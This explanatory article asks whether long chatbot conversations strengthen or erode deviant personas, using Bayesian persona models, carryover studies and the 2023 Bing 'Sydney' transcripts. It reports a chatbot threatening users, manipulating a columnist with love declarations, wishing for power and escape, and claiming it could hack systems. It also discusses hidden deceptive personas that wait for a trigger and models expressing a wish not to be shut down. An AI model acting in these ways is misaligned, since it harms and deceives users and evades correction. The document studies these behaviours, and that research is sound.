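# Whether long conversations deepen or wear away deviant AI characters

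## How a chatbot holds a character, and what it means for one to deepen

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to behave like a helpful, even-tempered character that researchers call the Assistant. Chatbots do not always stay in this character. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced "Sydney", a character that threatened some users and declared its love to others. Researchers disagree about whether an unwanted character grows stronger or wears off as a conversation goes on.

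Such a character, or persona, is a consistent pattern of voice, stated traits and conduct in a model's output. The term does not imply an inner self. A persona's behaviour can vary with the setting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends but remains one person with one set of values. Similarly, a chatbot that turns chatty after fifty messages may still have the same persona. A deviant persona, such as a hostile or deceptive one, has stated aims or conduct that go against what the developer intended.

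### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating until the reply is complete (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*).

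To hold a conversation, the software adds the user's message to the sequence, lets the model generate a reply, adds the next message after that reply, and so on. One user message and the model's reply to it make a turn. The model's context is all the text it reads before replying, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages so far and the model's own earlier replies. The model has no other memory within a conversation, and its weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same throughout.

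Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells programmers to send the whole conversation with each request. It notes that the earlier "assistant" messages need not have come from the model, so programmers can write them themselves. OpenAI can store the history on its own servers, but it still bills every earlier token as input to each new reply, up to a maximum it calls the context window.

Shanahan and colleagues imagine asking a chatbot to think of an object and then playing twenty questions with it. The chatbot does not pick an object at the start. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. The researchers suggest thinking of a chatbot's character in the same way. The text so far leaves a range of characters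 open, and each further reply narrows or shifts that range.

Earlier text in a conversation improves a chatbot's answers more often than it worsens them. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers at the end of full conversations with answers to the same last message sent alone, and estimated that 44.7% differed materially. The full-conversation answer scored higher for user satisfaction in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%. A chatbot that ignored context would be a poor one, even though relying on context sometimes causes trouble.

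### Where the Assistant comes from

In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in books, web pages, code and conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting human text well requires some representation of the people in it. In a story, for example, Linda might ask David to recommend her for a job that he also wants. To continue that story, the model has to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore leaves the model able to simulate many personas, including unpleasant ones.

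It also produces a model that developers can already turn into a crude chatbot. They once did so by opening the context with sample dialogues in which an "Assistant" behaved well (one early set-up used fourteen) and letting the model continue the pattern. This works through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights.

Post-training does change the weights. Developers run the model on dialogues between a user and the Assistant, reinforce helpful and accurate replies, and discourage harmful ones. In Marks and colleagues' account, this refines one of the many personas the model learned in pretraining, and each reply is still a prediction of what the Assistant would say next. They are unsure how complete this account is. Post-training might also create goals that belong to no persona, and they expect more room for such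 goals as developers do more post-training.

Some evidence that the Assistant begins to form in pretraining comes from the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. Researchers average the activations over replies that show a trait, then subtract the average over replies that do not. The result is a direction that represents the trait. They can add this direction to the activations and see what the model writes, a technique known as steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished chatbot. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that after further training on third-person stories about human characters, models could show those characters' traits when speaking as the Assistant, even though the stories contained nothing about the Assistant.

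The system prompt is the third ingredient and the easiest to change. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the software places before the conversation, and may give the Assistant a name, a tone or a list of forbidden subjects. Unlike post-training, it is only text, which the model reads along with the rest of the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues observe that the opening description of a character is necessarily brief, so the conversation that follows will extend it and may overwrite it. With several of Anthropic's current models, developers can reinforce the description by adding system instructions partway through a conversation, with the same authority as those at the start.

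### A remark becomes input

In an invented example, a tenant with a broken boiler asks a chatbot for a polite email to the landlord. The chatbot writes one and adds that landlords can be forgetful about repairs. In the second turn, the tenant asks for a shorter version. The model's input now includes its own remark, which makes a similar one a little more likely, and the chatbot comments that this landlord may be hoping the problem goes away. In the third turn, the tenant asks what to do if no answer comes by Friday. The chatbot lists sensible steps and recommends keeping copies because, it says, people like this deny things later. In the fourth turn, the tenant mentions a flatmate who thinks the landlord is simply busy, and the chatbot calls the flatmate naive. In the fifth turn, the tenant asks for a thank-you note to the plumber. The chatbot writes it but warns that the plumber probably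 reports to the landlord.

The tenant never asked the chatbot to be suspicious, but by the fifth turn the context contains four suspicious remarks from the chatbot. It is harder to say whether they caused the fifth, because the context also includes a silent landlord and a cold flat, which would give any speaker some reason to be suspicious.

To isolate the effect of a model's own words, one has to change them and keep everything else the same. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 openly available models. He inserted a Yes or a No as the model's first answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess, so the two versions of each conversation differed in a single token. In 21 of the models, the swap changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other,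 a very small model, it changed by 71. A first Yes did not always make a second Yes more likely. The share of question pairs in which it did ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another, and in the 12% model it rose to 81% when the system prompt asked for a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. So a model's own words do affect what it says next, but they don't always make it more likely to repeat the same answer. The test used one-word answers inserted by the experimenter, which is very different from an ordinary conversation.

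Errors show a more regular pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of mistakes in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, and larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this drop, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

### Three things that "deepening" can mean

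Deepening means that a deviant persona becomes more likely, more extreme or harder to dislodge as the conversation grows. Erosion is the fading of any persona, including the Assistant, over a conversation. The two are easily confused. If a chatbot no longer behaves like the Assistant after a hundred turns, the Assistant persona has eroded, but it takes further evidence to show that another character has replaced it. Persona drift is measured movement away from the starting persona in any direction.

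"More likely" here means that if one reran the tenant's conversation a thousand times, more of the fifth replies than of the first would contain a suspicious remark. Researchers often look for this through carryover, in which a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured carryover for refusals, among other behaviours, by treating a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. On one set of risky requests, three open models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and about 33% of the time after any other reply. Some of that gap may come from the order of the questions, since the experimenters had placed similar ones next to each other and the effect weakened when they shuffled the topics.

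Carryover alone does not make a persona deepen indefinitely. Suppose those two probabilities stay fixed and a conversation starts with a reply that is not a refusal. The chance of a refusal is then 33% on the next turn, 52% on the one after and 63% on the third, and it levels off near 77%. The influence of any one reply is multiplied by 0.57 each turn, so about 6% of it is left after five turns. For a persona to keep deepening over hundreds of turns, the probabilities themselves would have to shift as the context lengthens.

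"More extreme" refers to how severe the remarks are, not how often they occur. The tenant's chatbot moved from remarks about forgetful landlords to one about an informing plumber, which is a change in severity even if every reply contained exactly one such remark. *FIGS* (2026), a five-turn test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), found that 6% of failures came in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly. Of the most severe failures, 99% came after the first reply. But the simulated users also applied more pressure and flattery over the conversation, so the rising severity reflects what the users did as well as what the models had already written.

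A persona has become harder to reverse if the same correction works less well late in the conversation than early on. To test this, one could have the tenant ask for plain facts after turn two or after turn fifty, and count how often the suspicion returns. This property can vary independently of the others. For example, a chatbot playing a lurid villain might drop the part at the first plain request, while a mildly sour one might stay sour through several. A user's objection adds a message to the context but removes nothing, so the remarks that prompted it stay in the model's input.

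### What researchers can measure

The most common measure is the rate of harmful replies, which is the share of answers that break the rules across many requests. Researchers test the effect of length by varying the amount of earlier conversation and keeping everything else the same. *DelusionEval* (2026), which studies chatbot behaviours linked to users' delusions, does this by adding a set number of earlier messages from the same conversation and recomputing the rate. It also runs a separate analysis to distinguish the effect of the amount of context from the effect of how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour.

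Such rates are hard to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that they depend on which requests the testers chose, on the model's settings, and on whether success is judged on one try or the best of many. The rates are also an imperfect measure of persona, because a model can give a harmful answer in the Assistant's usual courteous voice, and a hostile character can spend a whole conversation on harmless topics.

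Rates also miss changes in rare behaviour. If the chance of a given hostile reply rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a sample of a hundred replies will probably not include it either before or after the change. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of that reply directly. They usually express it as a negative log-likelihood, −log P(reply | context), which in this case falls from 13.8 to 6.9. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses this quantity to trace how a model's resistance weakens as examples accumulate, well before the model complies. But the figure covers only one wording, and the model may have become more or less hostile in other words.

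To measure tone and character, most studies rely on judges, generally a second language model with a scoring guide. How reliable these judges are depends on the task. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared their judge of harmful replies with a human on 200 samples, and the two agreed 91.6% of the time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers. The models were fairly dependable on violence but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where only one judge called most answers unsafe. High raw agreement can also be misleading. One of the six gave translated versions of an answer the same safety verdict almost 99% of the time, but it gave nearly everything the same verdict, and its consistency after correction for chance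 was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judging slow changes of character is probably more like judging advice than judging violence.

One remedy is to add a test that needs no judge. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, asks the model for a single command with no introduction and uses a program to check whether it complied. The result is unambiguous, though a model might fail simply because it is wordy.

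The last measure uses a model's activations. Researchers find a direction in them that separates the Assistant from other personas, then compute how far along it each reply lies. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for openly released models. Distance from the Assistant is also not the same as danger. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position in one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful replies in the next. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the one playing the demon did more harm. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and does not treat it as the one true location of the Assistant.

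### The question in dispute

There are five main views on whether a longer conversation deepens a deviant persona and, if it does, what accumulates. More than one may be true. The first extends Marks and colleagues' account of training to the conversation itself: the text is evidence about who is speaking, so each hostile reply makes a hostile speaker a more likely guess for the next one. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* represents a simpler view, that the model continues a pattern of examples by ordinary in-context learning, which need not involve a change of speaker. Work on Crescendo, in which a conversation moves in small steps from harmless requests to one the model would refuse if asked directly, suggests that the harmless-looking context hides the harm and leaves the character unchanged. Lu and colleagues hold that post-training ties the model only loosely to the Assistant, and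 that some kinds of conversation pull it away. The fifth view is that long conversations wear away all characters, including deviant ones, because the text that set them up becomes a smaller and more distant part of what the model reads.

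## The Sydney conversations of February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, which ran on a language model from OpenAI. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, described an interface that could run searches and summarise the results, so the model's context could contain web pages as well as the user's messages. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers, and within days some were posting conversations in which it insulted, threatened or courted them. In some of these it used the name Sydney, the developers' code name for the project.

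### Kevin Roose's two hours with Bing

The best-documented session is Kevin Roose's. Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for about two hours on the night of 14 February, and his newspaper published the full transcript of about 10,000 words. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen other users' screenshots and wanted to test the chatbot's boundaries.

Roose brought up the name Sydney himself. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan reproduce the opening messages in *Toward cultural interpretability*. Roose asked who he was talking to, and the chatbot said it was Bing. He asked for its internal code name, and it apologised and declined. He then asked whether the name was Sydney, and it replied, "How did you know that?"

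*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) traces the first change in the chatbot's tone to a run of questions from Roose that presupposed an inner life, such as how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like to have. After four of these, its formal style gave way to repetitive, almost childlike sentences about wanting to see the northern lights. The chatbot did not welcome every question of this kind. It answered one about its rules by writing that it wanted to feel happy emotions and asking to change the topic (BigDATAwire, 2023), but Roose kept going.

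Roose then introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea that everyone has a "shadow self" made up of the desires they hide, and asked about Bing's. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the chatbot asked him not to judge it, then wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and to escape the chatbox. Roose asked what destructive acts would satisfy its shadow self. Twice the chatbot produced a list and a safety filter deleted it from the screen. Each time, Roose pressed the chatbot to continue. It called him "pushy or manipulative" and eventually asked him to leave it alone. Roose apologised for being too forward, and the chatbot wrote that it forgave him.

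Roose asked Bing's chatbot who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol. When he asked for surnames, it gave them, with a short story about each person. Roine and colleagues point out that textbooks commonly use these three names in examples, so the model was probably filling in a plausible answer. Roose told the chatbot that he could not find the names on the companies' websites and asked whether they were real. It replied that the names were false and that its makers were hiding from it, and asked whether he thought this was fair. Roose suggested that the makers feared it would become too powerful and betray them. The chatbot agreed and listed ways it could do harm, including hacking into any system. When he asked how, the filter deleted its answer.

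Roose pressed again, but this time the chatbot did not respond angrily. It asked whether he trusted and liked it, and he answered, "i trust you and i like you!" It then asked whether it could tell him a secret, and said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. It claimed to have told nobody, although Roose had typed the name in his third message.

The declarations of love fill roughly the last third of the transcript. Roose wrote that he was happily married, and the chatbot replied that he was married but not happy. He accused it of "love-bombing", which means overwhelming someone with affection to manipulate them, and it answered that it wanted to "love-learn" him. He asked about programming languages and its favourite films, but it kept returning to love.

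Finally Roose asked the chatbot to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake. Roine and colleagues treat this as the point where the pattern broke, because the chatbot returned to its neutral, informative style. But Allyn (2023), reporting for NPR, notes that after giving detailed advice on choosing a rake, the chatbot wrote that it just wanted to love Roose and be loved by him. The earlier love talk was still in the model's context.

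Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, measured how surprising each of Roose's messages was given the earlier conversation. They used a second language model, LLaMA-2, to compute each message's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for more surprising messages. The scores started low and jumped when Roose first mentioned the shadow self, when he asked the chatbot to embrace it, and when he asked it to imagine destructive acts. They stayed high afterwards, apart from brief drops when he tried to change the subject or asked for search mode.

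This confirms that Roose's most unusual questions came before the most lurid replies, but the measure is crude. It adds up the surprise of every token, so longer messages tend to score higher. In a larger set of conversations that Burden and colleagues studied, the score for a whole conversation correlated at 0.949 with the length of the user's messages. The LLaMA-2 scores were also based on only the latest 2,000 tokens, so by the time of the love declarations they no longer took the early questions into account. And because the scores cover only what Roose wrote, they do not measure how far the chatbot had moved from its intended character.

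### Sessions that turned hostile over a single disagreement

In Roose's session, the length of the conversation, the intimacy of the questions and the pressure on the chatbot all increased together. Other sessions help to separate these three factors. In one widely circulated session, a user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, and the user replied that it was 2023. The user asked nothing about feelings or hidden selves, but by the end, according to The Ringer, the chatbot was calling the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and demanding an apology.

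The evidence for that exchange is weaker than for Roose's. The Washington Post could not verify it for *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, and the insults it quotes differ slightly in wording from The Ringer's. When one of the Post's own reporters called the chatbot Sydney, the chatbot became defensive and abruptly ended the conversation. Roose had used the same name within his first three messages and got a surprised but friendly reply, so the name alone did not determine which character would answer.

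The chatbot was also hostile in a session with the Associated Press. According to The Week's *Microsoft's AI chatbot is saying it wants to be human*, it complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods.

*Bing Unbound* (2023) describes how the chatbot threatened to expose a user's personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job after he had tweeted about trying to extract its hidden instructions. Another user in the same roundup asked it to read an article about extracting those instructions, and it denied that the method could work. In a case like the second, the provocation may come from a web page the model has just read, and the user's own messages can be mild.

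These sessions all involved contradiction or accusation. If the reports are accurate, the chatbot could turn hostile without two hours of probing. The hostile character also appeared before the February launch. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had rattled users months earlier. Roose's questions may have drawn the character out and shaped it, but something like it was already easy to elicit.

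### Microsoft's diagnosis

Within about a week of the launch, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first seven days of testing. Microsoft wrote there that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". According to Microsoft, this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes tried to reflect the tone of the user's questions, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft added that this style took a lot of prompting to produce and that most users would not run into it.

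The two causes should produce different replies. If the model has lost track of the question, its replies should fit the latest message badly, whatever the user's tone. If it mirrors the user's tone, its replies should fit that message well and turn hostile mainly with hostile users.

The first cause doesn't explain Roose's transcript well. Jones and colleagues show that the late replies followed his wording almost phrase by phrase. When he wrote that he didn't exactly trust the chatbot because part of him suspected manipulation, it reused the structure of his sentence and turned the suspicion into curiosity about its love. The model was still responding closely to what he had just written. Its replies did become repetitive, as the post described, though some of the repetition was inventive.

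Mirroring explains more, particularly the early slide from factual answers into emotional ones. It explains the anger less well, since Roose was persistent but friendly, and also the last third, when he was trying to calm the conversation down. For mirroring to explain the *Avatar 2* conversation, the user would have to have been rude first, and the published accounts mention only a correction.

In a follow-up post, Microsoft repeated that very long sessions could confuse the model and announced a limit on their length. It reported that about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages, which is at least 25 turns if each question and each reply counts as a message. It did not report how many of those conversations had gone wrong, or how many short ones had. Without both figures, outsiders cannot check the company's impression that trouble began at 15 questions.

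Microsoft's executives told the press much the same. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports two remarks that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, made to Roose: that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and that the further a user teased the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it moved from reality. The second remark describes a character becoming more extreme with continued prompting, but Scott offered no measurements, and he also told Roose that he did not know why Bing had declared its love. Another executive, Mehdi, told Allyn that the company did not regret the release, because laboratory testing could find only so much. The earlier reports of a hostile Sydney weaken that defence somewhat, because users outside the lab had also made them, and had done so before the launch.

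### What a transcript can and cannot show

A complete transcript establishes the order of events. Roose's shows that the declaration of love did not come from nowhere, although he described it that way at the time. It also shows that the love talk persisted through several changes of subject and resumed after he asked about buying a rake.

The session does not clearly show whether the character became harder to dislodge. Roose's apology ended the anger midway through, while repeated attempts near the end failed to stop the declarations of love, but he was trying to end different behaviours by different means. An apology naturally ends a quarrel, whereas a question about films does not answer a declaration of love.

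The larger gap is that there was no control conversation. One control could have been a new session that started with the exchange about trust, to test whether the declaration of love depended on the preceding hour. Another could have been two hours of talk about garden tools, followed by the question about the shadow self. Outside researchers could not run these comparisons properly because Microsoft never released the model for study and changed the product within days. Roose told The Ringer that the revised chatbot would no longer discuss its feelings or its rules.

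Even an exact repeat might have gone differently, since the same messages can produce different replies. The transcript also omits part of the model's input, and it doesn't show whether the deleted lists stayed in the model's context after they vanished from Roose's screen. If they stayed, the model's input still included its own destructive suggestions. Otherwise, its later replies built on a milder conversation than the one Roose remembered.

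Users also chose which sessions the public saw. Pirate Wires, a sceptical commentary site, complained that much of the Sydney material consisted of screenshots from largely anonymous people. If, hypothetically, testers held a million conversations and one in ten thousand turned hostile, they would have a hundred hostile conversations to post, and few would bother to post the dull ones. The screenshots can therefore show that a behaviour occurred, but not how often it occurred or how its frequency changed with conversation length.

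Larger collections solve only part of this problem. Burden and colleagues also analysed about 40,000 conversations in which testers had tried to get harmful output from several models. The most harmful fifth tended to be longer than the least harmful fifth, though their lengths overlapped a great deal. The researchers then tried to predict harm from the length and complexity of the user's messages alone, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions scored 0.818 for a model without safety training but only 0.622 for one trained on human feedback. It is also unclear whether longer conversations led to harm or the reverse, since a tester may have kept going because an answer was promising or because the model had refused.

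### Rival readings of the Sydney episode

One reading is that a character grew stronger as the session went on. The best evidence for this is the last third of Roose's transcript, where the chatbot kept declaring its love against his stated wishes. But the session does not show one character growing steadily. The chatbot was by turns wistful, destructive, angry, forgiving and infatuated, and the anger disappeared before the love began. This reading therefore requires a single emotional, needy speaker behind all of these moods. A more specific version, in which training the Assistant had left a hidden opposite character that the conversation brought out, depends on evidence from outside the transcript.

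Another reading is that the user steered the conversation. Roine and colleagues argue that the model followed familiar story templates and that Roose kept supplying the next one: hidden makers, then a machine that frightens them, then a confidant it can trust. Jones and colleagues quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who thought the system had predicted that Roose wanted an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. They add that Roose spent the session asking for secrets and offering friendship while ignoring most of the chatbot's questions about him, so a secret declaration of love was a reasonable next move in that kind of dialogue. This reading accounts well for the timing of each change but less well for what happened once Roose wanted the story to stop, unless his earlier messages, still in the context, outweighed his new ones.

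Microsoft's idea that the model copied the user's tone assumes the least of these readings, since it involves neither a lasting character nor a plot. Jones and colleagues' examples show how closely the chatbot copied Roose, down to the structure of his sentences. But it often used his phrasing to contradict him. When he wrote that the conversation was "pretty weird", the chatbot answered in the same form that it was "pretty normal", then said that the two of them were perfect for each other.

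## The view that a conversation is evidence about who is speaking

In early March 2023, about two weeks after Roose's session with Bing, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) offered an explanation of Sydney. It proposed that the text so far, including the model's own replies, is evidence about who is speaking, so a hostile reply points to a hostile character. This explanation did not assume that the model was confused or that it copied its user's tone.

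### A weighted mixture of speakers

Nardo built on simulator theory, an account of language models that the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022. It separates the trained network, called the simulator, from the characters that appear in its output, called simulacra. Marks and colleagues write that, on this kind of view, the network is like a simulation engine. It doesn't steer its characters toward goals of its own, just as the laws of physics don't steer people.

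Shanahan and colleagues use the same vocabulary and compare the chatbot to an improvising actor with no part prepared in advance. Many of the parts it can play come from stock plots in the training text. For example, a conversation that starts to resemble a love triangle can lead the chatbot to play a rejected lover. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model has no real self behind its roles, so the rejected lover is just another role.

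In Nardo's version, the model's prediction is a weighted average of what each possible speaker would say:

P(reply | text) = Σₛ wₛ × Pₛ(reply | text)

Here s stands for each possible speaker, Pₛ is the probability that speaker s would give that reply, and wₛ is the weight on that speaker. The weights follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Each wₛ is proportional to the speaker's prior weight (its share before the conversation starts) times the probability that this speaker would have produced the text so far. A speaker who would hardly ever have written that text ends up with almost no weight. Nardo claims only that models update in a "roughly-bayesian way", and the formula does not require the network to contain an explicit list of speakers.

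Post-training and the system prompt set how likely each possible speaker is before the conversation starts. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left the Assistant badly underwritten, asking the model to play a kind of AI that did not yet exist and telling it little about the character except that it was helpful. If that is right, many different speakers are plausible at the start, and the conversation can greatly change which one is most likely.

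### One hostile reply against 44 good ones

Suppose there are only two possible speakers. The Assistant says something hostile in 0.1% of its replies, and a deviant character does so in 10%. The odds on the deviant are its probability divided by the Assistant's. By Bayes' rule, each reply multiplies these odds by the deviant's chance of giving that reply divided by the Assistant's chance of giving it. A hostile reply therefore multiplies the odds by 10%/0.1%, or 100. A non-hostile reply divides them by only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. Since 1.11^44 is about 100, it takes about 44 non-hostile replies to cancel one hostile one.

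If the deviant starts with a weight of 1%, the numbers are as follows.

| Replies so far | Weight on the deviant | Chance that the next reply is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.2% |
| One hostile | 50% | 5.1% |
| Two hostile | 99% | 9.9% |
| One hostile, then 10 good | 26% | 2.7% |
| One hostile, then 20 good | 11% | 1.2% |
| One hostile, then 44 good | 1% | 0.2% |

Recovery is slow because the Assistant would also say most of what the deviant character says, so a good reply is only weak evidence of which one is speaking. Recovery is also uncertain. After one hostile reply, the chance that none of the next 44 replies is hostile is only about 48%.

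In this example the deviant persona deepens in two ways. Hostile replies become more likely, and the change becomes harder to reverse, since it takes about 88 good replies to cancel two hostile ones. But the chance of a hostile reply never passes 10%, the deviant's own rate, and the remarks do not become more severe. They would do so only if the mixture contained several deviants, some nastier than others, so that each severe remark shifted weight towards the worst of them.

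On this view, length alone makes no difference on average. If the model writes every reply itself and follows Bayes' rule exactly, the outcome is the same as if it had picked one speaker at random before the first turn and kept to it. Across many conversations, the share of hostile replies is 0.2% at both turn 1 and turn 100, but many of those replies fall in the few conversations where the deviant took over. A researcher would therefore find strong carryover (a 5.1% chance of hostility after an opening hostile reply, against about 0.2% after a good one), even though long conversations were no worse overall than short ones.

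Hostility can rise with conversation length on average only if the model departs from Bayes' rule or something besides its own replies shifts the weights it gives to possible characters. A user's messages can shift them, because people talk differently to a search engine than to a lonely confidant. Roose's questions about a shadow self fit a lonely confidant much better than a search engine.

### The Waluigi effect

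Nardo also claimed that training a model to have some property makes a character with the exact opposite property easier to bring out. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's ill-natured counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games.

Nardo argues that a rule in ordinary text can be evidence that people break it. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants is probably one where people have discussed them, so a model that reads the ban should predict breaches of it. Nardo also argues that it takes a lot of information to specify the traits of a polite, honest assistant, but very little more to flip them. Fiction also tends to pair a hero with an opposite, so anyone who has met the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can guess roughly what Cruella de Vil will be like.

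An instruction to be good raises the mixture's weight on both sincere speakers and pretenders. Nardo's example is a character who says he hates croissants. He may mean it, or he may secretly love them and be hiding it because he lives under a tyranny that opposes them. Nardo also argues that training on human ratings cannot remove the pretenders, because they give the approved answers too, and that it might make the problem worse.

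Commenters under the post disputed that last step. The training rewards the sincere character for approved answers just as much as the pretender, so the pretender has no advantage unless it somehow earns better ratings. People also suspected that Bing's chatbot had received little of this training, in which case the training could hardly explain its behaviour. Nardo pointed to experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models with more such training were more likely to express worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. That is some evidence of a side effect, but a model that openly states such a preference is not obviously hiding an opposite character.

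### Whether the deviant character is a trap

The post's boldest conjecture is that these opposite characters are attractors, or what mathematicians call absorbing states, meaning that a conversation will eventually fall into one and never leave. Nardo argues that a single line the Assistant would never say eliminates it from the mixture, but no reply eliminates a pretender, because a pretender can say anything the Assistant would. Nardo offered Sydney as evidence because, in the published examples, the chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

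The worked example has much the same asymmetry but no trap. Good replies slowly restore the Assistant, because each is slightly more typical of the Assistant than of a character who is hostile a tenth of the time. Recovery is slower with a subtler deviant. If it is hostile in only 1% of replies, a hostile reply raises the odds of the deviant just tenfold, but cancelling that takes about 254 good replies. Recovery stops altogether only if the deviant's good behaviour is indistinguishable from the Assistant's, because good replies then carry no information.

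A character that behaves perfectly until it meets a particular cue can meet that condition, but one that is hostile at a steady rate cannot, because the more often it is hostile, the less often it is good. Nardo moved towards this position in the comments, suggesting that the deviant characters that survive training are deceptive from the start and that a different phrase would trigger each one. If so, the danger depends on whether the cue comes up, and a long conversation matters mainly because it gives the cue more chances to appear.

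The claim that collapse is inevitable has a separate flaw. One commenter imagined a good character that always outputs A and a bad one that outputs A or B with equal probability, each with a starting weight of 50%. Every A doubles the odds on the good character, so each one makes a later B less likely. The chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50% rather than approaching 100%.

Others defended the claim by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If it sees just its last ten outputs, it never has more than ten A's as evidence for the good character, so the weight on the bad one never falls below 1 in 1,025. The model is then certain to output a B eventually. If the bad character outputs only B's after its first one, the model never returns to the good character. Nardo accepted that limited memory favours the bad character but dropped the word "inevitable" and described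 such states as approximately absorbing. A model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word for ever.

This rescue works only if the window is short. Once ten A's have filled a window of ten, the wait for a B averages about 2,050 outputs, but with a window of twenty it averages about two million. Current models can read far more than twenty replies. The rescue also requires that the bad character never behave well again once exposed, which fits badly with Nardo's remark that rude people are sometimes polite. If the bad character still produces A half the time, a run of ten A's will eventually push the last B out of the ten-output window and bring the good character back. That also takes about 2,050 outputs on average, so over a very long sequence the model would spend about half its time in each state.

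The Sydney transcripts also show changes in both directions. Roose's apology ended the chatbot's anger, and his question about a rake brought back its neutral style before the love talk resumed. Slow recovery would produce this kind of relapse, since one neutral exchange is weak evidence about who is speaking. Experiments that measure reversals directly are a better test than exchanges that users chose to post.

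### Models that are more than predictors

So far the argument has treated a chatbot as a predictor of text. Shanahan and colleagues restricted their account to base models, which have not had the post-training that the chatbots people use have had. Marks and colleagues describe several results that a pure predictor should not produce. In one experiment, they wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin to choose between a task that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful task that it tends to avoid. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. In one version, the model wrote the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. This lean held across many versions. The pretrained model underlying Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

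The Assistant's preferences affected the outcome here even though the model was writing the user's words. Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when researchers give it the start of a list of instructions for producing anthrax, even in a document with no Assistant. Marks and colleagues conclude that the claim that post-training only changes how much weight the model gives each existing speaker is somewhat too strong.

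They think this is compatible with the persona account. The Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes, including other speakers' lines. Alternatively, post-training might have added something like a content filter to a model that otherwise still works by prediction. In one study they cite, under 1% of the features that researchers identified in a post-trained model's activations were specific to post-training. But even a few new features could matter a lot if they govern refusals, as some appear to.

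For long conversations, this objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. If post-training has built an aversion to hostility into the network, a hostile reply in the context may shift later replies much less than the hundredfold rise in the example implies. The shift could also vary between models with different training. Marks and colleagues did not find that personas became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

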